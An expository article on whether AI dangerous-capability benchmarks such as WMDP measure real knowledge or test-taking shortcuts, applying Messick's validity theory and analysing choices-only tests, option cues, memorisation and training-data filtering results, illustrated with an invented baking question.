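# Do AI models answer dangerous-capability questions by knowledge or by shortcuts? How to test it

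## What a correct answer to a hazard question is meant to show

A hazard benchmark is a fixed set of questions meant to measure knowledge or skill that could help cause serious harm. AI developers test their models with these benchmarks, mostly on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and publish the scores in the safety documents that accompany a release. The reasoning is that someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a network usually lacks some of the necessary knowledge, and a model that answers expert questions on the subject may be able to supply it. A high score is therefore a reason for concern, while a low score offers some reassurance.

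This reasoning depends on how the model arrived at its answers. The response process is the series of steps a person or model takes to get from a question to an answer. Question writers usually have one process in mind, such as remembering a fact about a virus or following a piece of code line by line. A model may reach the same answer, and get the same score, by a shortcut, which is a route that needs neither the knowledge nor the reasoning the question was meant to test. On a multiple-choice question, the shortcut can be as simple as picking the longest option.

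### WMDP, its proxies and its scores

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a prominent public hazard benchmark. It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) described 4,157 questions in the first version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, then cut the set to 3,668 for the version published at a machine-learning conference later that year. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The benchmark is used to estimate a model's hazardous knowledge and to test methods of "unlearning", which try to remove that knowledge. Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-to-run evaluations, lists both uses on its *WMDP* page.

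The "proxy" in the benchmark's name means that its questions cover knowledge that comes before the hazardous knowledge, lies next to it or forms one component of it. Li and colleagues wrote them this way because a public list of questions on the most dangerous material would spread that material. Reviewers also removed the questions they judged especially hazardous, according to *The WMDP Benchmark*, the launch post from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that convened the project. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues tested two open models on 122 removed biology questions, which were kept private, and on the public biology questions. Each model's accuracy on the two sets was similar, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable support for the proxy, but the private questions came out of the same writing process, so a shortcut that works on the public set could also work on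 the private set and produce similar scores.

Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They add that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine facts into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. They concede that a model which has memorised key biological concepts may do as well on a given question as one that understands them. They expect this to be a particular problem in biology, because they drew many of those questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. For policy, they suggest that a model scoring above some threshold could go on to fuller evaluation, such as testing by biosecurity experts.

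A low score is more informative than a high one only if nothing except missing knowledge lowered it. A model may know the answer and refuse to give it. Li and colleagues raised this possibility for their unlearned models and looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers on the models' internal states. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. Yet when they trained an unlearned model further on cybersecurity text, its WMDP score recovered. The extra training may have taught the material again or brought back knowledge that was still there. In either case, the low score described the model only as it was when tested.

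With current models, evaluators mostly have to interpret high scores. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which the same developer issued later that year under its new name, SpaceXAI, both report WMDP results measured without the usual safeguards.

| Test-taker | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | four options |
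| Human baseline | 61% | 43% | none given | xAI |
| GPT-4 (first version of WMDP) | 81.6% | 59.7% | 51.8% | Li and colleagues |
| Grok 4 | 87% | 83% | 79% | xAI |
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 90% | 91% | xAI |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 83.2% | SpaceXAI |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 90.1% | SpaceXAI |

Small differences between scores mean little. The two-point gap between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 in chemistry amounts to about eight of 408 questions. xAI also warns that the human baselines probably understate what experts with experience in the exact field would score. SpaceXAI placed Grok 4.6 below its safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications) and inferred "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor", where uplift is the gain in a person's success at a task from having the model's help. Given the caveat of Li and colleagues about high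 scores, this reassuring conclusion is compatible with scores around 90 percent, but it also means that readers can conclude very little from the percentage alone. The developer does not report in either card, alongside the WMDP scores, how the model does when it sees the options without the questions.

### Messick's account of validity

Educational testing has dealt with the same problem for decades, and its most influential treatment is the work of Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service. In 1989 he defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a shorter statement from 1995, stresses that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and not to the test as such. On this view nobody can say whether WMDP "is valid". One can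 only examine whether a given score supports a given claim, for example that a model holds expert knowledge of virology. The construct is the knowledge or ability that the test is meant to measure, and Messick distinguished six aspects of the case that a score reflects it:

- The content aspect concerns whether the questions are relevant to the subject, cover its important parts and are technically sound.
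- The substantive aspect concerns the theory of how test-takers produce their answers, together with evidence that they really do it that way.
- The structural aspect concerns whether the method of scoring fits the structure of the subject.
- The generalizability aspect concerns whether the meaning of the score carries over to other groups, settings and tasks.
- The external aspect concerns whether scores relate to other measures, and to behaviour outside the test, as theory predicts.
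- The consequential aspect concerns what happens when people act on the scores, including any bias or unfairness.

The substantive aspect has two requirements. First, the tasks must sample the processes that matter in a field as well as its topics. A chemistry test that covers every topic but asks only for definitions would not meet this requirement. Second, the evaluator must gather evidence that test-takers actually use the expected processes, rather than rely only on the judgement of experts who read the questions. The expert review of WMDP provides evidence about content, but it cannot meet the second requirement because reviewers do not see how a model reaches its answers.

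Messick listed several sources for such evidence: people thinking aloud while they work, records of their eye movements, correlations among parts of the test, response times for parts of a task, and mathematical or computer models of how people do the task. A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards its answer, is the closest equivalent to thinking aloud, though whether it shows what determined the answer is a separate problem. Evaluators of AI have one advantage over examiners of students, which is that they can ask a model the same question many times, removing or altering a different part each time, and the model need not remember earlier attempts. Messick thought direct probes of the response process were possibly the most illuminating evidence, but he did not require them. An evaluator who cannot get one form of evidence may rely more on others, provided that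 the whole argument is still compelling.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association and two partner bodies published in 2014, turned this thinking into professional guidance. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) lists the five sources of evidence in this tradition: content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and consequences. Lin defines evidence on response processes as evidence about whether the mechanisms behind the outputs match the processes that the interpretation of the score assumes. Lin argues that a test validated on people does not stay valid when the test-taker is a language model, because the model may produce the same answers in a different way, so this match needs fresh evidence.

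### What pushes a score up or down

Messick named two general threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct reliably raises or lowers scores.

Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores when clues in the wording or format give the answer away, or when the test-taker already knows the test material. Messick's example is a sight-reading exam in which the musician has practised the piece before. On a hazard benchmark, this can happen when the answer options contain a cue, or through item contamination, where a test question, or a close copy with its answer, appears in the model's training data or search results.

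Construct-irrelevant difficulty lowers scores. For example, a chemistry exam written in difficult English understates what a poor reader knows about chemistry. A model may likewise lose marks because it refuses to answer or because the scoring program cannot read its answer's format. Lin cites work in which trivial formatting changes, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, moved a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Construct-irrelevant difficulty and easiness can also affect the same score and partly cancel out, which leaves a plausible total that is a poor measure of the construct.

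Messick called deciding what counts as irrelevant to a construct tricky and contentious. For example, skill at explaining mathematics is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct that some educators call mathematical power. Hazard benchmarks have the same difficulty with memorised facts. Reciting a fact is a legitimate way to answer if the benchmark is meant to measure possession of hazardous knowledge, but it is a shortcut if the benchmark is meant to measure the ability to solve new technical problems.

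### Writing down the intended process

An evaluator should write down the intended response process before running the test, because almost any pattern of answers can look like the expected one once the results are in. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adapts a suitable four-step procedure from educational measurement, in which the evaluator defines the inference to be drawn from the score, specifies the conditions under which it would hold, collects evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. For a single question, this becomes a short note listing the construct, the facts the test-taker must already know, the information it must take from the question, the steps that lead from these to the answer, and any other routes the evaluator will accept. The note ends with predictions of how the answer should change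 if the evaluator alters the question.

Different WMDP questions need different notes. In the first version, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions were in categories where the test-taker reviews machine-level code, reviews functions or dissects network packets. The intended process for these questions starts from material in the question, while many biology questions call for a fact that the test-taker must already know. A model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other, and a single percentage for the whole benchmark would not show the difference.

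Here is an invented question about bread. A baker makes two batches of the same dough but puts twice the usual salt in the second. How will the second batch compare with the first after an hour in a warm kitchen?

- A. It will have risen more.
- B. It will have risen less, because salt draws water out of the yeast cells and slows them down.
- C. It will have risen by the same amount.
- D. It will have turned to liquid.

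Suppose the question is meant to measure the ability to work out how a change in a recipe affects the dough. The evaluator would then write roughly this note: The model identifies that only the salt differs. It recalls that salt draws water out of cells, and infers that the yeast will produce gas more slowly and that the dough will therefore rise less. If the baker halved the salt instead, the answer should switch to A.

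A model can choose B in at least five ways. It may recall the common kitchen fact that salt slows yeast. It may infer the result by the steps in the note. It may rule out D as absurd and C because it would make a question about a difference pointless, then guess between the other two. It may follow a cue, since B is the longest option and the only one that gives a reason. Or it may remember the question and its answer from training. Only inference fits the note, though recall would also count if the question were meant to test plain knowledge of baking. Elimination is a mixed case because ruling out a distractor (a wrong option) sometimes takes knowledge of baking and sometimes doesn't.

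No single test separates all five routes, but there is a test for each pair.

| Routes to tell apart | Test | How the results differ |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and inference | Replace the salt with an invented powder that, according to the question, draws water out of cells | Inference still works; there is no stored fact to recall |
| Recall and elimination | Remove the options | Recall still gives "it rises less"; elimination has nothing to work on |
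| Recall and a cue | Give all four options the same length and a reason each | Recall survives; the cue is gone |
| Recall and memory of the item | Reword the question and reorder the options | Recall survives; memory of the wording or the letter weakens |
| Inference and elimination | Remove the options | Inference survives; elimination fails |
| Inference and a cue | Hide the question (a choices-only test) | Inference has no premises left; the cue still works |
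| Inference and memory of the item | Halve the salt, so that A becomes correct | Inference switches to A; memory stays with B |
| Elimination and a cue | Even out the form of the options and keep their content | Elimination survives; the cue is gone |
| Elimination and memory of the item | Replace the weak distractors with plausible ones | Elimination gets harder; the remembered answer still stands out |
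| A cue and memory of the item | Write new, unpublished questions with the same cue | The cue still works; there is nothing to remember |

In practice, a model may use several routes on one question, and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. The evaluator therefore can't tell how the model reached any single answer and has to compare accuracy over many questions. Some tests also detect more than one route. For example, a correct answer in a choices-only test may come from a cue or from a memory triggered by the options alone. Option B is also a true statement about salt and yeast, so a model that knows some baking might pick it without seeing the question, which is one reason to keep explanations out of the options.

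### Does the process matter if the answers are right?

One objection is that a correct fact is equally useful to someone seeking harmful help whether the model reasons its way to it or recites it. On this view, evaluators should count right answers and ignore how the model produced them.

The objection is sound for recall. A memorised hazardous fact is still hazardous knowledge, although a model that can answer a question may be unable to help anyone carry out the task. The objection does not extend to the other shortcuts, because they work only inside the test. People who ask a model for help do not supply four candidate answers with the correct one among them, so the model has no cues to use or options to eliminate. Memory of a test item is also of little use on a problem with different details. Whether a shortcut is relevant depends on whether the model can still use it in the situation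 that the score is meant to predict. Messick treats reading ability in the same way. If a job requires reading as well as subject knowledge, reading ability is relevant to predicting performance in the job, even though it distorts a measure of subject knowledge alone.

How much knowledge a score reflects depends on how well the model guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and gets them right, and on the rest it picks the correct option with probability g. Its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)g, which gives k = (s − g)/(1 − g). If the model scores 90 percent and guesses blindly among four options on the questions it doesn't know (g = 0.25), it knows about 87 percent of the answers. If it can always rule out two wrong options, g is 0.5 and k falls to 80 percent. If cues lead it to the right option 70 percent of the time, k is only 67 percent. The 70 percent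 figure is hypothetical, but models do beat chance on parts of WMDP with the question hidden, so an evaluator cannot assume g = 0.25.

The better argument for simply counting correct answers is that an inflated score errs on the safe side. If a high score only leads to closer examination of a model, as Li and colleagues suggest, a false alarm means some additional testing. This is a fair defence of WMDP as a first screen, but it is weaker when people act on the score directly, because those actions can do damage. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to one small model, its accuracy on ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4 to 22.9 percent, and on computer security from 63 to 50 percent. Errors also don't always fall on the safe side, since refusals and formatting problems lower scores. And once shortcuts have helped to bring several models close to 90 percent, a real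 gain in knowledge will hardly show in the score.

An evaluator can apply the substantive aspect to a language model by listing the information an answer should depend on, then checking whether the answer depends on it. Lin points out that models produce their outputs by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), which need not resemble the psychological process that a human test presupposes. If the substantive aspect required a model to think as a chemist does, no model could pass. But Lin's main examples are statements such as "I feel anxious", whose human meaning involves experience, whereas knowledge of chemistry does not involve experience. Lin similarly proposes that researchers develop computational versions of psychological constructs that keep a construct's role in the theory but allow a different mechanism.

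### Messick or a network of correlated measures?

Researchers also disagree about whether Messick's theory is the right one to borrow. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers an older account, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl put forward in 1955. They defined a construct by its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations between constructs and observable measures. Human reasoning, for example, should show up in tasks such as continuing a number sequence and should correlate with working memory. Researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores correlate with other scores as the network predicts. For WMDP, the network might predict that scores correlate strongly with those on other virology tests, less with those on general biology tests and least with those on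 tax law tests.

Freiesleben objects that Messick's account deals with the inferences people draw from a score and offers little help in working out what the construct is. For something as contested as "reasoning" in a language model, working out the construct comes first. The network approach is also more practical with AI than with people, because psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, while running one more benchmark on the same model is easy.

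The main difficulty for the network approach is that a language model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the "capabilities" standard statistical methods extract from correlated benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. Larger models do better on both virology and tax law, so scores on the two correlate whether or not the subjects have anything else in common. To address this, Kearns proposes a statistical model that allows for measurement error and in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores. It predicted results on benchmarks outside the original data better than a method based on size trends.

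Even after accounting for model size, correlations cannot reveal a shortcut that several tests share. If every test in the network is multiple choice, a model that is good at spotting cues will do well on all of them, and the scores will correlate just as the theory predicts. The network can therefore supplement evidence about the response process but not replace it. Messick's external aspect of validity already covers correlations with other measures.

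Messick's inferential account seems the better starting point for hazard benchmarks, because the constructs they measure are narrower than "reasoning" and their scores are used in decisions about release and safeguards. Freiesleben in effect allows for this. He notes that inferential accounts have served for narrow constructs such as weather forecasting, and that anyone using the network account would need to draw on them when considering the legal or ethical implications of scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the inferential approach in their joint article. The network account becomes more important when a developer makes a broader claim, for instance that a model "reasons like a virologist".

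A third account, by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, is stricter than both. As Lin summarises it, a measure is valid only if the attribute really exists in the test-taker and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. An evaluator can still apply the causal idea on a smaller scale by changing what the model sees, without settling which attributes it has. If the model keeps choosing the right option after the evaluator removes the question, it did not need the question to find the answer.

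## Testing whether the options alone give the answer

The choices-only test, which hides the question and shows only the options, is the easiest check an evaluator can run on a multiple-choice hazard benchmark. Models get about half of WMDP's biology questions right this way, twice the rate of blind guessing, so the options reveal a good deal about the answer. This may not mean the benchmark is faulty, because a model that knows biology is also better at choosing among biology options, even without seeing the question.

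### How to run the test

1. Run the benchmark in the ordinary way and save the model's answer to every question.
2. Delete the question and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Tell the model that the question is missing and that it must still choose.
3. Shuffle the options and run each item several times, so that a habit of choosing one letter cannot line up with the answer key by accident.
4. Repeat the test with several capable models, preferably from different developers.
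5. Work out the chance level, which is one divided by the number of options (averaged over the questions if the number varies).
6. Correct each score for chance and compare it with the same model's ordinary score, question by question.

The wording of the prompt in step 2 affects the result, because models often decline to answer a question they cannot see. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) told models to use "any strategy necessary". When they switched to the standard multiple-choice prompt from Inspect, an evaluation library, one small Gemini model's score fell from 48 to 41 percent on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. They attributed such drops mainly to models abstaining. Counting abstentions as wrong answers makes a benchmark look less vulnerable to shortcuts than it is, so evaluators should report them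 separately.

*Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by testing only models without chat training. It tested 17 of them on six benchmarks and recorded which option each model gave the highest probability. That works for open models, but the models in most safety documents are chat models, so testers have to solve the problem through the prompt.

The prompt may also name the subject. The chemistry prompt in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, opens with a task description specific to chemistry, followed by the question, the four options and the word "Answer:". If the tester deletes only the question, the task description still identifies the subject as chemistry. This is the right run to compare with the ordinary score, because only the question has been removed, but a second run without the task description shows how much that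 description contributed to the options-only score.

Shuffling the options made little difference in Cao and colleagues' experiments. On the harder part of ARC, average choices-only accuracy went from 38.37 to 38.19 percent, so a preference for certain letters explains almost none of the success there. Repeated shuffles are still useful for judging single questions. Cao and colleagues shuffled each question's options four times and flagged the question if the model was right at least twice. This is a lenient rule for discarding questions, because a model guessing blindly and independently would be right at least twice on 26 percent of four-option questions. It would be right at least three times on 5 percent and all four times on 0.4 percent.

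The correction for chance in step 6 is

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

A blind guesser gets 0 and a model that can always answer from the options gets 1. The correction lets us compare benchmarks with different numbers of options. A choices-only accuracy of 41 percent becomes 0.21 with four options and 0.34 with ten, because blind guessing would get 25 percent right with four options and 10 percent with ten. The correction is the earlier formula for the share of known answers, with the guessing rate set to blind chance.

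A score slightly above or below the 25 percent expected by chance can be luck. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, random guessing would score between about 22.6 and 27.4 percent in 95 of 100 runs. On the 408 chemistry questions, the range is wider, from about 21 to 29 percent.

### The result on WMDP's biology questions

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this test on WMDP because they needed to measure what models know about hazardous biology separately from their skill at taking tests. They gave three models the options without the questions. The second and third columns below come from their results or follow directly from them, and the last column is calculated from the number of questions they removed.

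| Model | Choices-only accuracy, all 1,273 questions | Corrected for chance | Choices-only accuracy, 868 kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.67% | 0.40 | about 34% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.38% | 0.35 | about 29% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 50.12% | 0.33 | about 27% |

Llama 3.3 scored highest of the three models, and it is unlikely to have done so by memorizing the test. O'Brien and colleagues included it because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

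All three models chose correctly on 405 questions, or 31.81 percent of the set. If they had guessed at random and independently, they would all have been right on about 20 (1,273 × ¼ × ¼ × ¼). If each model had kept its actual accuracy but its correct answers had been spread randomly across the questions, all three would have been right on about 179. The larger overlap suggests that some sets of options reveal the answer much more than others. O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 as open to shortcuts and kept the other 868 as a subset called WMDP-Bio Robust.

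The kept questions look cleaner than they are. The three models' scores on these 868 questions, shown in the table as 34, 29 and 27 percent, are not far from 25 percent, but the selection would have lowered them whatever the questions were like. It removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly, so each model lost 405 correct answers and no wrong ones. Their correct answers fell from 696, 654 and 638 to 291, 249 and 233.

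Suppose every question leaked to the same degree, and each of the three models had an independent 52 percent chance of answering any question correctly. All three would be right on about 14 percent of the questions. Once the evaluator removed those, each model's accuracy on the rest would fall to 44 percent, even though the remaining questions leaked as much as the removed ones. A fourth model with the same ability would still score 52 percent. Three models guessing at random would score 23.8 percent after the same selection, and all three real models score above that. To measure how much the 868 questions still leak, an evaluator has to use a model that was not used to choose them.

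The number of questions such a filter flags by chance depends on how many models must agree and how many options there are. If m models guess blindly on N questions with a chance level of c, they will all be right on about N × cᵐ questions. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) presents a benchmark of two-way choices taken from the work records of AI agents. It shows four judge models only the two candidates and drops a question if all four choose correctly. Blind guessing would remove one question in 16, or about 113 of the 1,809 that reached this stage, but the filter removed 1,080.

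A question can also pass a choices-only filter and still contain cues that work only when a model sees the question and options together. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that no model could detect from part of the input. They then examined SNLI, a dataset in which a model sees two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Earlier work had labelled some of its examples "hard" because models failed on them when they saw only the second sentence. Feng and colleagues gave such a model a few trivial patterns from the first sentence as well, and it could solve 15 percent of the hard examples. In a multiple-choice test, the equivalent would be a question about sourdough in which only the correct option contains the word "sourdough". A model could match the word to find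 the answer, but a choices-only filter would miss this cue. Calling the 868 questions "robust" therefore overstates what the filter can show.

### Training a classifier on the options

Asking a model to choose an answer without the question measures only the cues that the model already picks up. To look for cues that such a test misses, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on sets of options with the correct answer marked, without the questions. Where a benchmark had no separate training set, they trained on a random half of the test set and measured accuracy on the other half.

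| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 4 | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 10 | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10 | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag (continuing an everyday scene) | 4 | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
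| GoldenSwag (a corrected subset of HellaSwag) | 4 | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored 23 percent when Chandak and colleagues prompted it with only the options, and 41 percent after they trained it. Corrected for chance, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.34, so prompting alone missed more than half of the above-chance accuracy the model could learn to get.

GoldenSwag shows that low choices-only accuracy under prompting doesn't rule out patterns that a trained classifier can find. HellaSwag was well known for letting models answer without the question, and other researchers produced GoldenSwag as a subset with fewer of its flaws. Choices-only accuracy is lower on GoldenSwag when evaluators just prompt a model, but the trained classifier did better on it than on the original. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered WMDP by prompting, so the 868 questions they kept might contain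 patterns that a trained classifier would find. An evaluator could train a classifier on half of them and test it on the other half, but 434 questions are few to learn from, so failing to find patterns would be weak evidence that there are none.

Even the trained classifier's accuracy is only a lower bound on how much the options reveal, since a better classifier might find more. Chandak and colleagues express the true limit using total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far two distributions differ. With two options in random order, the best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2, where d is the distance between the distribution of pairs with the correct option first and that of pairs with it second. An accuracy of 83 percent on TruthfulQA v2 therefore means that d is at least 0.66, which is also the corrected score in the table. With two options, the score corrected for chance is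 thus a lower bound on d, and so on how distinguishable right and wrong options are.

The classifier's figures are easy to over-read because it was trained on labelled questions from the same benchmark, and a model under evaluation normally hasn't been. The 41 percent reflects the information in the MMLU-Pro options, while the 23 percent reflects how much of it one model used without that training. A developer who trained a model on many questions in a benchmark's style might raise its score from 23 percent towards 41 percent without teaching it the subject.

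The other difficulty is that the benchmarks' wrong options come from different sources. Chandak and colleagues note that leaks seem worse when language models write the wrong options, as GPT-4 Turbo did for MMLU-Pro. A classifier may then be learning to tell a person's writing from a machine's. WMDP's questions came from experts, so we can't assume its leak is the same size as on these other benchmarks.

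The classifier learns some plainly superficial patterns. In one ten-option MMLU-Pro question on entropy, the option marked correct was the only one without a unit. Chandak and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, and it reached similar accuracy on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag. A model that small probably encodes little knowledge of medicine or law, so surface patterns are the more likely explanation for its accuracy on those benchmarks. DeBERTa learned nothing useful on the ten-option sets.

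### What models do when they cannot see the question

A model's success when it sees only the answer options may not be a flaw in the benchmark or the model, though evaluators usually treat it as a flaw in one or both. A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one, and answering without the question may itself take knowledge.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested the first objection on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Srikanth and Rudinger edited the first statement, called the context, so that a model seeing only the second would fail. Models given both statements still got most of these cases right, which means they were using the context. They conclude that success on partial input is reason to suspect a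 model of ignoring the context but doesn't prove it. Chandak and colleagues accept the same limit on their own results.

Balepur and colleagues studied the second objection. They tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks (ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA), with and without the question text, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. All the models beat chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy from the options alone in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the question was present. Longer reasoning added very little.

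To see how the models were choosing, one of the researchers sorted 180 choices-only reasoning traces on ARC from three of the models, and a second researcher labelled 20 of them independently, with 93 percent agreement. They found five strategies, illustrated here mostly with examples from the kitchen:

- The model recalls a fact about an option, such as that baking powder gives off gas when wet.
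- It rules out an option that is false whatever the question was, such as "yeast is a mineral".
- It notes what the options have in common or how they differ, for instance that three are spices and one is a raising agent.
- It guesses what the question was and answers that.
- It follows a shallow cue. One model in the study chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list.

Balepur and colleagues regard only the last of these as clearly bypassing the test. In their regression on ARC, a trace that used a shallow cue had about half the odds of reaching the right answer as one that didn't. On MMLU, no strategy reliably predicted success or failure.

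Models sometimes guess the hidden question from the options. Among the ARC traces in which the model proposed a question, the proposal matched the hidden one in 83 percent of the traces with a correct answer and 9 percent of those with a wrong answer. On MMLU, the figures were 77 and 13 percent. A model that infers from four options that the question is about raising agents, and then picks the raising agent, has used its knowledge of baking.

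The 83 percent needs some care, though, because a model can come up with the right question after it has chosen an answer. Given the options cinnamon, baking powder, vanilla and nutmeg, a model may infer that the question is probably about what makes a cake rise and choose baking powder. It may instead choose baking powder because it is the only item that isn't a flavouring, and then write down a question that makes this choice correct. Both traces contain the right question and the right answer. One of the published traces is much like the second. Given oil, coal, trees and aluminium, the model looks for the odd one out, chooses trees as the only renewable option, and then arrives at a question about renewable resources.

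A high match rate among successes would occur in either case, because picking the right answer makes the question easier to guess. The evidence also depends on the traces accurately showing how the models chose. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways and treat the traces as soft evidence.

They could not rule out memory either, although no proposed question matched a hidden one word for word. Cao and colleagues think memory of the test is the main cause of choices-only success. In one experiment, they kept the correct option and replaced the three wrong ones with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. Qwen2-72B's choices-only accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.8 to 35.3 percent, which they take to mean that the model had memorised particular sets of options. They also trained models on test questions, and choices-only accuracy then rose far more in the subjects used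 for training than in others.

The training experiment shows that memory can produce the effect, but swapping the wrong options would also lower the score of a model that infers the question from the options. Cinnamon, vanilla and nutmeg help to identify the question about baking powder, while wrong options picked at random from other cookery questions would not. For WMDP, Llama 3.3's high score is a reason to favour inference or cues over memory as the explanation.

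None of this evidence comes from a hazard benchmark. ARC tests grade-school science that every large model knows, so knowledge is most likely to help there. In specialised virology, a model may know too little to infer the missing question from the options, and may rely more on their form. A better test would change how much biology a model knows and check whether its accuracy on the suspect questions changes too.

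### Models trained without the biology

O'Brien and colleagues have data that come close to such a test. They mainly wanted to find out whether removing text on dangerous biology from the training data would keep a model from learning about it. They trained models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The final phase of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more scientific writing and more examples of instructions and answers.

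One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the strongly filtered model, a filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 that are typical of the hazardous literature. This removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in the final phase. The weakly filtered model had the same filter in the main phase. In the final phase, a second program, trained to recognise hazardous biology, re-examined the documents the filter had caught and restored many of them, so only 4.96 percent were removed. Scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

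They then asked all three models WMDP's biology questions in the ordinary way, with the question shown:

| Training text | All questions | 405 "shortcut" questions | 868 "robust" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

(The 39.91 percent does not quite agree with the two figures beside it, which imply 39.28 percent. The difference is about eight questions.)

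In the table, the unfiltered model scores 30 points higher on the shortcut questions than on the robust ones. O'Brien and colleagues take this gap as confirmation that the original benchmark contains patterns a model can exploit. But the gap would also appear if the 405 shortcut questions were easier. Three models could answer them from the options alone, possibly because the facts involved are widely known.

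Comparing scores down the columns is more informative. Strongly filtering biology out of the training data lowered accuracy by 24 points on the 405 questions (from 73.33 to 49.14 percent) and by 9 points on the 868 robust ones (from 43.20 to 34.68 percent). If models answered the 405 questions only through cues such as the length of an option, the filtering should have made little difference to their scores on them. The strongly filtered model lost 98 correct answers among the 405 and 74 among the 868, so more than half of the measured loss of knowledge was in the third of the benchmark that the shortcut filter had removed.

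The discarded questions therefore measure knowledge as well as test-taking, but they don't necessarily measure it better than the kept ones, because of a floor effect. A model that knows nothing still gets about 25 percent by guessing. The unfiltered model scored 48 points above that floor on the discarded questions but only 18 points above it on the kept, robust ones. A filter that erased half of what the model knew about each set would lower its score by about 24 points on the discarded questions and 9 on the kept ones, which is almost exactly what happened.

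| Questions | Points above 25%, unfiltered | Share of these lost, weak filter | Share lost, strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (405) | 48.3 | 34% | 50% |
| Robust (868) | 18.2 | 51% | 47% |

Proportionally, the strong filter lowered scores on both sets about equally, and the weak filter lowered them more on the robust set. The difference between the 24-point and 9-point drops is therefore mostly due to the model's different starting scores on the two sets. Even allowing for this floor effect, the results count against the view that the 405 questions test only shortcuts, because if they did, scores on them should have barely dropped.

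The row for the weak filter also suggests that the robust questions were not very sensitive to differences between models this small. The strongly filtered model answered seven more of the 868 robust questions correctly than the weakly filtered one, a difference well within chance. On the shortcut questions, the weakly filtered model did better by 31 questions, as expected.

The proportions in the table assume a floor of 25 percent for both sets, which is probably too low for the shortcut questions because a model that knows no biology could still use any cues in the options. If cues alone raised such a model's score to 45 percent, only 28 points of the unfiltered model's score on those questions would reflect knowledge, and the strong filter would have removed 85 percent of that. The right floor is the strongly filtered model's choices-only score on those 405 questions, but the table includes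 only scores with the question shown. O'Brien and colleagues have released the models, so another evaluator could measure the choices-only score.

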